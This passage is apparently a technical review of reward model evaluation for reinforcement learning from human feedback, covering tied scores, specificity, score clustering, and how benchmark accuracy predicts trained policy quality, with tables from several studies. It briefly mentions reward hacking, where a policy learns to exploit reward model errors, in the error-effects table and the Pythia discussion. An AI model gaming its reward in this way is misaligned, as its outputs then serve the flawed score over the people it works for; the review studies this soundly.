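Suppose a reward model scores red 3, green 2.5, violet 2 and brown 0.5. The gap between violet and brown is 1.5 and the spread from red to violet is 1, so the prompt passes both parts. If violet scores 1.5 instead, the gap is 1 and the spread is 1.5. The ranking is still perfect, but the prompt fails the margin part. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant or adding the same offset to each doesn't affect either result.

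According to Viswanathan and colleagues, the Ties score weights accuracy at 0.6 and margin at 0.4, which matches the scores they report. They also say that Ties makes up one sixteenth of the total benchmark score, but this is probably a misprint. Malik and colleagues take an unweighted average over six domains, so the share is one sixth, although Ties contains only about 5% of the prompts. The top model on their leaderboard scored 81.2 on Ties, and nine of the 20 models listed below it scored higher on that subset.

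The margin part has two weaknesses. It is harder to pass on prompts with more correct answers, since random errors spread seven scores over a wider range than two (about 2.4 times as wide if the errors are normally distributed). A prompt can also pass despite large score differences between equally good answers, as long as the gap to the incorrect ones is larger. For example, a prompt passes if two correct answers score 10 and 5.1 and an incorrect one scores 0, but a policy that samples only the two correct answers would still learn to produce the first more often.

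### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring the two requirements separately. Let u be an answer's true quality, in whole-number levels, and let ε be the score difference below which two answers count as tied.

- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(A) > r(B) + ε when u(A) > u(B).
- Specificity is the probability that |r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε when u(A) = u(B).

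Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. With ε = 0, accuracy as Razin and colleagues define it is an average of the two measures, weighted by how often the answers in a pair differ in quality and how often they don't. If 20% of pairs are true ties, a continuous reward model that ranks all the others correctly is about 80% accurate. Its accuracy would be 100% on benchmarks that leave out tied pairs.

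The main example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The table shows some scores from Skywork V1, a published reward model.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
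| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Hsieh and Strýcová won the same match as partners, but their reward scores differ by 6.5 points. Djokovic scores 18 points higher than Farah, which at β = 1 would multiply the odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million. At a tolerance of 3, Viswanathan and colleagues calculate a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% for this prompt.

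A reward model can even rank every pair of unequal answers correctly and still have low specificity. Suppose

r(x, y) = s · u(x, y) + c(x) + error

where s is the distance between neighboring quality levels and the error is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. Two errors never differ by as much as s, so a better answer always scores higher. But two equally good answers get different scores because their errors differ. If ε is measured in units of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε), and discriminative ability for neighboring levels is 1 − ε²/2.

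| Treatment of the scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| Tolerance 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| One threshold halfway between two levels | 100% | 100% |

The average of the two measures peaks at 83.3%, at a tolerance of 2/3. If the answers have only two quality levels, replacing each score above the halfway point with 1 and each score below it with 0 brings both measures to 100%. A good threshold therefore exists, but the developer still has to find it.

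Perfect ranking is also too much to expect. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s/2, raw scores put a good answer above a bad one 92% of the time. The halfway threshold lowers this to 71%, but it also cuts the share in the wrong order from 8% to 2.5%. The other 27% are ties. Two equally good answers get the same score 73% of the time with the threshold and never with raw scores. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, for normal errors and two quality levels, the threshold improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity at any tolerance from 0 up to s.

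### Clustering the scores

In practice, nobody knows the quality levels, so their method groups answers whose scores are close. It has three steps.

1. The reward model scores each answer four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The variation gives a standard deviation for each score.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the method treats the scores as normally distributed and calculates the probability that they differ by less than Δ.
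3. It forms clusters in which this probability exceeds a minimum p\* for every pair, then replaces the scores with consecutive whole numbers, from the lowest cluster to the highest.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p\* is 0.8. Suppose dropout gives each Wimbledon answer a standard deviation of 2. The scores of Djokovic and Hsieh, 6.9 points apart, then have an 86% probability of lying within 10 points of each other, so the two answers can share a cluster. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 77% and they can't. This is odd, because greater uncertainty about the scores should make a tie easier to accept. Two answers can never share a cluster if their scores are more than Δ apart, since the probability is then below 50%. Clustering therefore depends mostly on the choice of Δ, which may explain why using between 3 and 12 dropout samples made almost no difference.

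Because Δ is in the reward model's own units, it has to be set for each model. The researchers chose Δ and p\* using 13 handwritten prompts. For ArmoRM, whose scores are much smaller, they used a Δ of 0.08. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 10 implies 99.995% agreement among annotators. Treating such a margin as a possible tie assumes that Skywork's margins greatly overstate that agreement.

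If dropout noise were negligible, clustering would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group and Cabal, Farah and both wrong answers in another. This would remove the false differences among the first three, but Cabal and Farah, who also won, would then score no higher than the wrong answers. The table shows the same trade-off on the Ties subset, giving each measure before and after clustering with a tolerance of about 10% of the spread of a prompt's scores.

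| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For all four models, the average of specificity and discriminative ability rose while the standard score fell. The standard score fell because of its accuracy part, which a prompt fails if even one correct answer ties with an incorrect one. For Skywork V1, the accuracy part dropped from 99.0 to 74.5, although the margin part rose from 52.0 to 62.8. Which measure is more useful depends on whether a false tie or a false difference harms training more.

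The size of the improvement for Skywork V1 is uncertain because an appendix lists its specificity under the same settings as 43.6 instead of 52.5. At 43.6, there would be almost no gain over the raw scores. Averaging the dropout scores without clustering them didn't improve specificity.

### Training on clustered rewards

In the hedging experiment, clustering largely prevented the decline. The policy still learned to hedge a little, but it kept following instructions, and its answer to the riddle eventually stopped changing. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

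Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four published reward models, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. They tested two KL coefficients on three benchmarks, giving 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. With clustering, they counted 10 improvements of more than one standard deviation and no significant declines. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH, averaged over three runs. The model scored 47.2 before training.

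| Reward model | β = 0.01: raw → clustered | β = 0.05: raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The drop to 33.4 with Skywork V2 comes from one failed run, in which the policy answered the example problems in the test prompt instead of the actual problem. That run also raised the standard deviation to 28.3, which is the only reason the drop doesn't count as significant. Some policies trained on raw rewards failed the same way, so clustering probably didn't introduce the problem, but it didn't reliably prevent it.

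One standard deviation is a weak threshold with three runs per setting. Still, chance alone should have produced about as many clear declines as improvements, so the pattern favors clustering. Much of the benefit on MATH came from reducing the harm done by training. With ArmoRM, the clustered reward still left the policy worse than before training, but by much less than raw scores did. For GRM, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 with raw scores helped more than clustering did at β = 0.01.

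Clustering also reduces the amount of training, because when all of a group's answers fall into one cluster, their advantages are all zero. Some of the gain may come from the policy moving less, and comparing policies at equal KL divergence would test this. All of these runs used the same base model and algorithm. The extra scoring made them about 15% slower.

### Where reward variance comes from

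Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes learning slow, which seems like a reason not to give answers the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. The policy learns something useful when scores differ between good and bad answers, but it learns to follow the reward model's errors when scores differ among equally good ones.

A prompt's reward variance is the sum of these two parts. In the earlier example with evenly spread errors and two quality levels, if the policy gives a good answer with probability p, the variance between the levels is p(1 − p) · s² and the variance within them is s²/12.

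| Share of good answers | Variance between levels | Variance within levels | Share that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 s² | 0.083 s² | 25% |
| 95% | 0.048 s² | 0.083 s² | 64% |
| 99% | 0.010 s² | 0.083 s² | 89% |

As the policy improves, score differences among equally good answers make up a growing share of the variance, so the same reward model becomes a worse guide for this policy. This could help explain why training on a fixed reward model often helps at first and does harm later. GRPO makes the problem worse by scaling up the remaining differences to a standard size, whereas clustering can reduce them to exactly zero.

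The reply doesn't contradict the theorem or remove the drawback of low variance. When clustering merges answers that really differ, the policy can't learn the difference. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could slow learning enough to lower the best performance a policy reaches.

### Judges that tie too often

A judge that gives every answer the same score has a specificity of 100% but is useless for training. Language models that grade in whole numbers also produce many ties. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on picking the better of two research ideas, as measured by peer reviews, citations or expert opinion. Judges restricted to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in 40% to 60% of pairs or more, while the paper's own Bradley-Terry models tied in about 1% or less.

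*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how such ties affect GRPO. Judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, and the weighted results became the reward. If six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8 and the others have 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The policy can learn to avoid the two worst answers but can't learn which of the other six is best.

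Judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties between answers than judges that marked it true or false in all eight training settings, and fewer groups in which every answer scored the same in seven. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one. On medical answers, the stronger judge's ratings agreed less often with the verdicts of more capable models than its true-or-false judgments did. Most of the differences between policies were small, but the results suggest that finer grades can help even when individual judgments are less accurate, provided the judge is good enough for the extra score differences to be meaningful.

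Averaging repeated judgments also breaks ties. Song and colleagues' reward model writes a critique before its score, so the score can vary between attempts. Averaging the scores from a 32-billion-parameter version had the following effect on four benchmarks.

| Scores averaged per answer | Tied pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

How much of this gain reflects better judgment depends on how the benchmarks score ties. If a tie counts as an error, deciding 7.7% of the pairs by coin flip would add 3.9 points, almost the entire improvement. If it counts as half correct, coin flips would add nothing. Averaging can also create false differences in reinforcement learning. Two equally good answers might average 7.125 and 7.25 over eight attempts, and GRPO would train on that difference as if it were real.

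### Counting ties

Benchmarks follow different rules when a reward model gives two answers the same score. Xin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, while *TIGER* (2026), which studies reward models that learn individual researchers' tastes, counts it as wrong. A benchmark can also leave tied pairs out of the calculation. The choice can change which model looks better. Suppose model 1 ties on half of all pairs and is right on 70% of the others, while model 2 never ties and is right on 65%. Model 1 scores 70% if ties are left out, 60% if they count as half correct, and 35% if they count as wrong, so it beats model 2 only when ties are left out.

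| A tie counts as | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% | 65% |
| Half correct | 60% | 65% |
| Excluded | 70% | 65% |

For reinforcement learning, counting ties as half correct is the most sensible of these rules. When GRPO samples two answers, a correct ranking pushes the policy in the right direction, a wrong one pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction, and a tie does nothing. The average push is therefore the share of correct rankings minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.20 for judge 1 and 0.30 for judge 2. Half credit always ranks judges in the same order as this difference. Excluding ties rewards a judge for deciding only the easy cases, and counting them as wrong penalizes a tie as much as a ranking that pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

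None of these rules covers pairs that really are tied, which most benchmarks leave out. *TIGER* includes a pair only if all its reference rankings agree on which idea is better. *Re-Search* (2026) kept the ties when it compared the averaged ratings of three language models with human judgments on 498 pairs of research ideas. Annotators chose the idea closer to a known solution or marked a tie, and agreed well with one another. The models' ratings matched the annotators' majority on 91.2% of all pairs. When both favored one idea over the other, they favored the same one 97.8% of the time. Most of the other disagreements were on pairs that were ties for the annotators but not for the models.

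## How well accuracy and its alternatives predict the trained policy

Training a policy on every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. This works only if the score predicts how good the trained policy will be. Studies have found correlations between benchmark score and policy quality that range from strongly positive to slightly negative.

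### Evidence for accuracy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes as the final test. They selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The language model first generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. To build each reward model's preference pairs, they took its highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer at a random rank as the rejected one. After training, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and a few untrained models.

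The researchers compared the resulting Arena scores with a dozen measures of reward model quality, which they released as a benchmark called PPE. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a reported overall correlation of 77%. Agreement between a reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models and the human ranking had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

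| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
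| *Starting model, no DPO* | – | 1178 |

Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was a high value among many combinations of measures and prompt categories. The correlation for the accuracies in the table is 0.71, and it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from.

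The training method also favored accuracy. DPO received only the pairs, so the size of the margins did not affect the policy. Models L, S and T would have produced identical training data. The study therefore shows that accuracy has some predictive value when training uses only the order of the scores. Frick and colleagues caution that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO.

They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

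### Similar accuracy, different regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy with PPO and best-of-N. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. Regret is the loss from training on a substitute instead of the ground truth. To estimate it, the researchers calculated

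(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the substitute, and π\* is the policy trained on the ground truth. A value of 0.6 means that the substitute achieved 60% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still gave quite different results, especially under PPO.

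A simple model of errors shows what accuracy would predict in an ideal case. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of any gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is then

sin²(180° · (accuracy − 0.5))

This share is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. If errors followed this model, a developer would need to know only the accuracy. But the best-of-N results included clear outliers, and for some combinations the true reward fell as N grew. Independent normal noise can't cause this decline, because with such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. Some of the errors must therefore have been concentrated among high-scoring answers.

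The choice of answers in the accuracy test also mattered. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best when the preferred answers ranked near the top by true reward and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers predicted regret better. This is plausible because PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks very good answers.

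Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation under PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation fell when the test prompts were rewritten to differ from those used to evaluate the policy. Expected calibration error had almost no correlation with regret (0.06).

### Reward models that don't suit the policy

Malik and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2025 with their benchmark, RewardBench 2. To test best-of-N, they had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

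The results were different with PPO. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, as long as they suited the policy. Scores below that range were a rough sign of poor results.

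Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. One group started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. This is a fairly small mismatch, since the two differ only in how the same base model was later trained. Another group was trained on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the published reward model directly.

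Differences in reward scale could explain part of the gap. The researchers found that the gap remained when they lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that change has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the scores by only 1.5. Published reward models can differ in scale by much more. The study also reports only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides differences in speed and stability.

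In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found, while building Nvidia's reasoning models, that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily lead to the best. They trained reward models of several sizes on 82,000 preference pairs, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The smaller models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality, which is hard to see from a three-point difference in accuracy.

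They also found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they trained the policy only on prompts from the reward model's own dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming. Even then, high overall accuracy didn't guarantee improvement on every benchmark. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a chat benchmark from 70.0 to 90.1 but lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 70.8 to 50.1. The researchers attribute this drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict compliance with instructions.

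### Errors that do little harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm from a ranking error depends on the policy, and that some errors help.

| Error | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| A poor answer's score is wrong but below the policy's average | Little harm |
| A very unlikely answer has the wrong score | Little harm early in training |
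| A likely, mediocre answer scores too low | May help the policy reach the best answer |
| A likely, bad answer has a middling score | May stall learning |
| A bad answer has the highest score | Reward hacking |

If every answer has its own logit, policy gradient changes that logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Training with exact gradients never lowers the policy's average score, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it, and its logit keeps falling. Suppose the average is 0, two bad answers should score −1 and −0.5, and the reward model swaps their scores. The swap reduces the reward model's accuracy, but training lowers both logits either way. Such an error is serious only if the reward model underrates the best available answer.

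Because the rate also depends on the answer's probability, a wrong score for a very unlikely answer has little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Let Δ be the largest error, and let T be the length of training. If the misjudged answers have a total starting probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10T))

then training on the wrong scores and training on the true ones lead to policies that differ by at most ε in total variation distance up to time T. This is the version for separate logits. The limit shrinks very quickly, however. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, it is about nine in a million at T = 1 and four in ten billion at T = 2.

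The guarantee therefore covers only short training, and an error that is harmless in a short run can ruin the policy in a long one. In the earlier example, the logit of the overrated answer D initially rises at a rate of only 0.009, compared with 0.26 for the best answer, A, but D makes up 89% of the optimal policy.

### When an accurate score stalls learning

In one of the paper's simulations, there are five possible answers, and the policy starts out strongly favoring a mediocre one. The table shows how fast each answer's probability grows at the start of training, relative to its current value, when the scores are accurate and when they wrongly give the mediocre answer −1.

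| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Growth, accurate scores | Growth, mediocre answer underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | +26.5% | −2.3% |
| Each of three bad answers | −1 | 15% | −28.5% | +1.2% |

With accurate scores, the best answer becomes less likely even though it has the highest advantage. The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast because the policy samples that answer ten times as often. Since softmax probabilities must sum to one, this faster rise lowers the best answer's probability.

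Escaping from the mediocre answer is slow. Once the policy produces almost nothing but these two answers, the probability q of the best one grows at the rate

2δ · q² · (1 − q)²

where δ is the difference between their rewards. Recovery takes roughly 1/(2δq) units of time. With δ = 0.2, this is about 250 units if q has fallen to 1%, and 2,500 if it has fallen to 0.1%.

Underrating the mediocre answer avoids this problem, but at the start of training the average true reward falls slightly under the wrong scores, at a rate of 0.009, while it rises at 0.23 under the accurate ones. If training is short, or a reward of 0.8 is good enough, the accurate scores are better.

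This example also shows a weakness of reward variance as a predictor. Under the starting policy, the accurate scores have a variance of 0.82 and the wrong scores 0.19. Razin and colleagues' bound still holds, but the variance collapses once the policy settles on the mediocre answer, and the starting variance doesn't predict that collapse.

### The theorem

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. They assume the following.

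- There is one prompt, every answer has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps without a KL penalty.
- Apart from the best answer, y\*, there is one mediocre answer with a positive reward. All other answers share the same reward, which is zero or less.
- The policy rarely gives y\*. The total probability of the bad answers is between 5% and 10% of the mediocre answer's reward, so between 4% and 8% if that reward is 0.8.

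Let t be the time until the average true reward comes within ε of the maximum, where ε is too small for the mediocre answer alone to be enough. Then, for positive constants c₁ and c₂,

accurate scores: t ≥ c₁ · π₀(y\*)^(−14/13)

mediocre answer scored as low as the bad ones: t ≤ c₂ · π₀(y\*)^(−1)

The difference between these times grows without limit as y\* becomes less likely. Their guaranteed ratio grows much more slowly because the exponents are so close, doubling only when the starting probability of y\* falls by a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192. The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because its bad answers start with a total probability of 45%, but it shows the same stall, as does a version that estimates the gradient from samples.

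The assumption of separate logits is the least realistic one for language models, and the paper also analyzes policies in which raising one answer's probability affects another's. If learning the mediocre answer works against the best one, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the two are similar enough, learning the mediocre answer can be a step toward the best one, and giving the mediocre answer a low score can prevent the policy from reaching the best. A good essay and a slightly worse one probably require the policy to learn many of the same things, so deliberately underrating decent answers would be risky.

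### Harm-aware accuracy

The theory suggests a more lenient way to count errors. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if r(rejected) < r(preferred). Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(preferred), r̄)

where r̄ is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, estimated from ten samples. If the policy's average is 1, the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the pair now counts as correct. If they score 1.2 and 1.5, it is still an error, because training would push the rejected answer up.

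Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the result of this comparison, and neither does multiplying all the scores by a positive constant. Harm-aware accuracy therefore ignores reward scale, just as ordinary accuracy does. It accounts for where the policy's average lies but not for the size of the margins. It also has a loophole, since a reward model that scores every benchmark answer below the policy's average gets 100%.

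Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 published reward models and four language models. They trained each language model with each reward model, using RLOO for two passes over about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, and repeated every run three times. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth. The rank correlations in the table are with the gain in true reward and were calculated from the published results. The table also shows how much of the largest possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each kind of accuracy.

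| Policy | Correlation: ordinary | Correlation: harm-aware | Loss: ordinary | Loss: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly a better predictor than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models, but made little or no difference to the correlation for the others. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the policy's own answers scored so low that almost every error still counted. All the correlations were below 0.4, and with 13 reward models a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be confidently distinguished from zero. Giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

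Neither measure predicted how well two of the reward models would work. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had the sixth-highest ordinary accuracy, at 82.8%, and produced the largest gain for OLMo but the worst result for the other three policies. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct beat its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons judged by a GPT model. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, at 77.8%, but produced the second-largest gain for two policies. It also led to the highest win rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, according to the GPT judge. This result is hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' view that a good accuracy score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF.

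### Partial credit

The theory also applies to rewards that a program calculates. Shang and colleagues added two requirements to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 points for each requirement met. The other gave 1 point for meeting both and nothing otherwise.

In one experiment, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The first requirement was much easier to learn. With partial credit, the policy fairly reliably learned only that one. With an all-or-nothing reward, it learned both requirements in about half of the runs and neither in the other half.

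When the policy initially met each of the two requirements about equally often, partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward both tended to work. With some other pairs, partial credit taught both requirements even though one was much easier, and in one such case the all-or-nothing reward failed. The all-or-nothing reward tends to fail when the policy almost never meets both requirements at first. The researchers mention earlier work that got good results by starting with partial credit and switching to the all-or-nothing reward later.

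### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Training | How it judged the policy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO, no KL penalty | Simulated ground truth | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Benchmarks | Little benefit above a moderate score |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | Simulated ground truth | −0.21 to 0.34 |

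The training algorithm explains part of the disagreement. DPO and best-of-N use only the order of the scores, while PPO and RLOO also respond to margins. Shang and colleagues normalized the scores in each batch to make the reward models comparable, but this doesn't fully equalize margins within prompts.

A correlation tends to be weaker among reward models that are nearly equally accurate, and the 13 models in the 2026 study were all between 77.8% and 86.4% accurate. A wider range doesn't guarantee that accuracy will predict the policies' gains, though. On RewardBench 2 prompts, the same models' accuracies ran from about 39% to 74% and correlated negatively with those gains. The benchmark's prompts differed from the training prompts, and performance on one set didn't carry over to the other.

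Studies also disagree on whether to test reward models on the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in doing so, but in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, accuracy on other models' answers was misleading. The way each group made its reward models can explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues flipped labels, which probably harms a reward model's judgment of all kinds of answers, so either test reveals the damage. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made some reward models better at judging the policy's answers and worse at judging other models' answers.

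Training length can also reverse a result. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, reward variance predicted much of the gain early in training, but reward hacking mattered more later. A study that stops after one epoch therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one that reports the best checkpoint of a long run.

The choice of simulated ground truth may matter most. Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model as the ground truth instead of ArmoRM. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and the gain in true reward, again calculated from the published results, rose from −0.11 to 0.76. The five reward models with the largest gains all belonged to the same Skywork series as the new ground truth, and none of them had ranked in the top four under ArmoRM. Related reward models probably share many errors, and when one of them serves as the ground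 truth, the shared errors count as correct judgments. This inflates both the measured accuracy of the other models and the apparent quality of the policies they train.

### What a fuller evaluation would report

A single accuracy figure can help developers rule out some weak reward models, especially for best-of-N. To choose a reward model for reinforcement learning, they would need to test it with the policy they intend to train and report several results.

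- **Accuracy on the policy's own answers to the training prompts**, with a separate figure for pairs in which both answers are good. PPO moves the policy toward such answers, so errors there become more important as training continues.
- **Specificity on equally good answers**, which ordinary accuracy tests leave out.
- **Reward variance within prompts**, measured after the normalization that training will use. Where possible, the report should estimate how much of the variance comes from errors.
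- **Typical margins divided by the KL coefficient**, compared with how strongly annotators actually prefer one answer to another.
- **Scores of the policy's most common answers.** A frequent answer that scores above the average but well below the best is a possible trap, particularly if the best answers are rare.
- **A short training run with several random seeds.** It should track quality and KL divergence at regular checkpoints, using human raters or a judge unrelated to the reward model. Of everything on this list, only a training run could have directly revealed that InternLM2-1.8B-Reward would improve one policy and ruin another.
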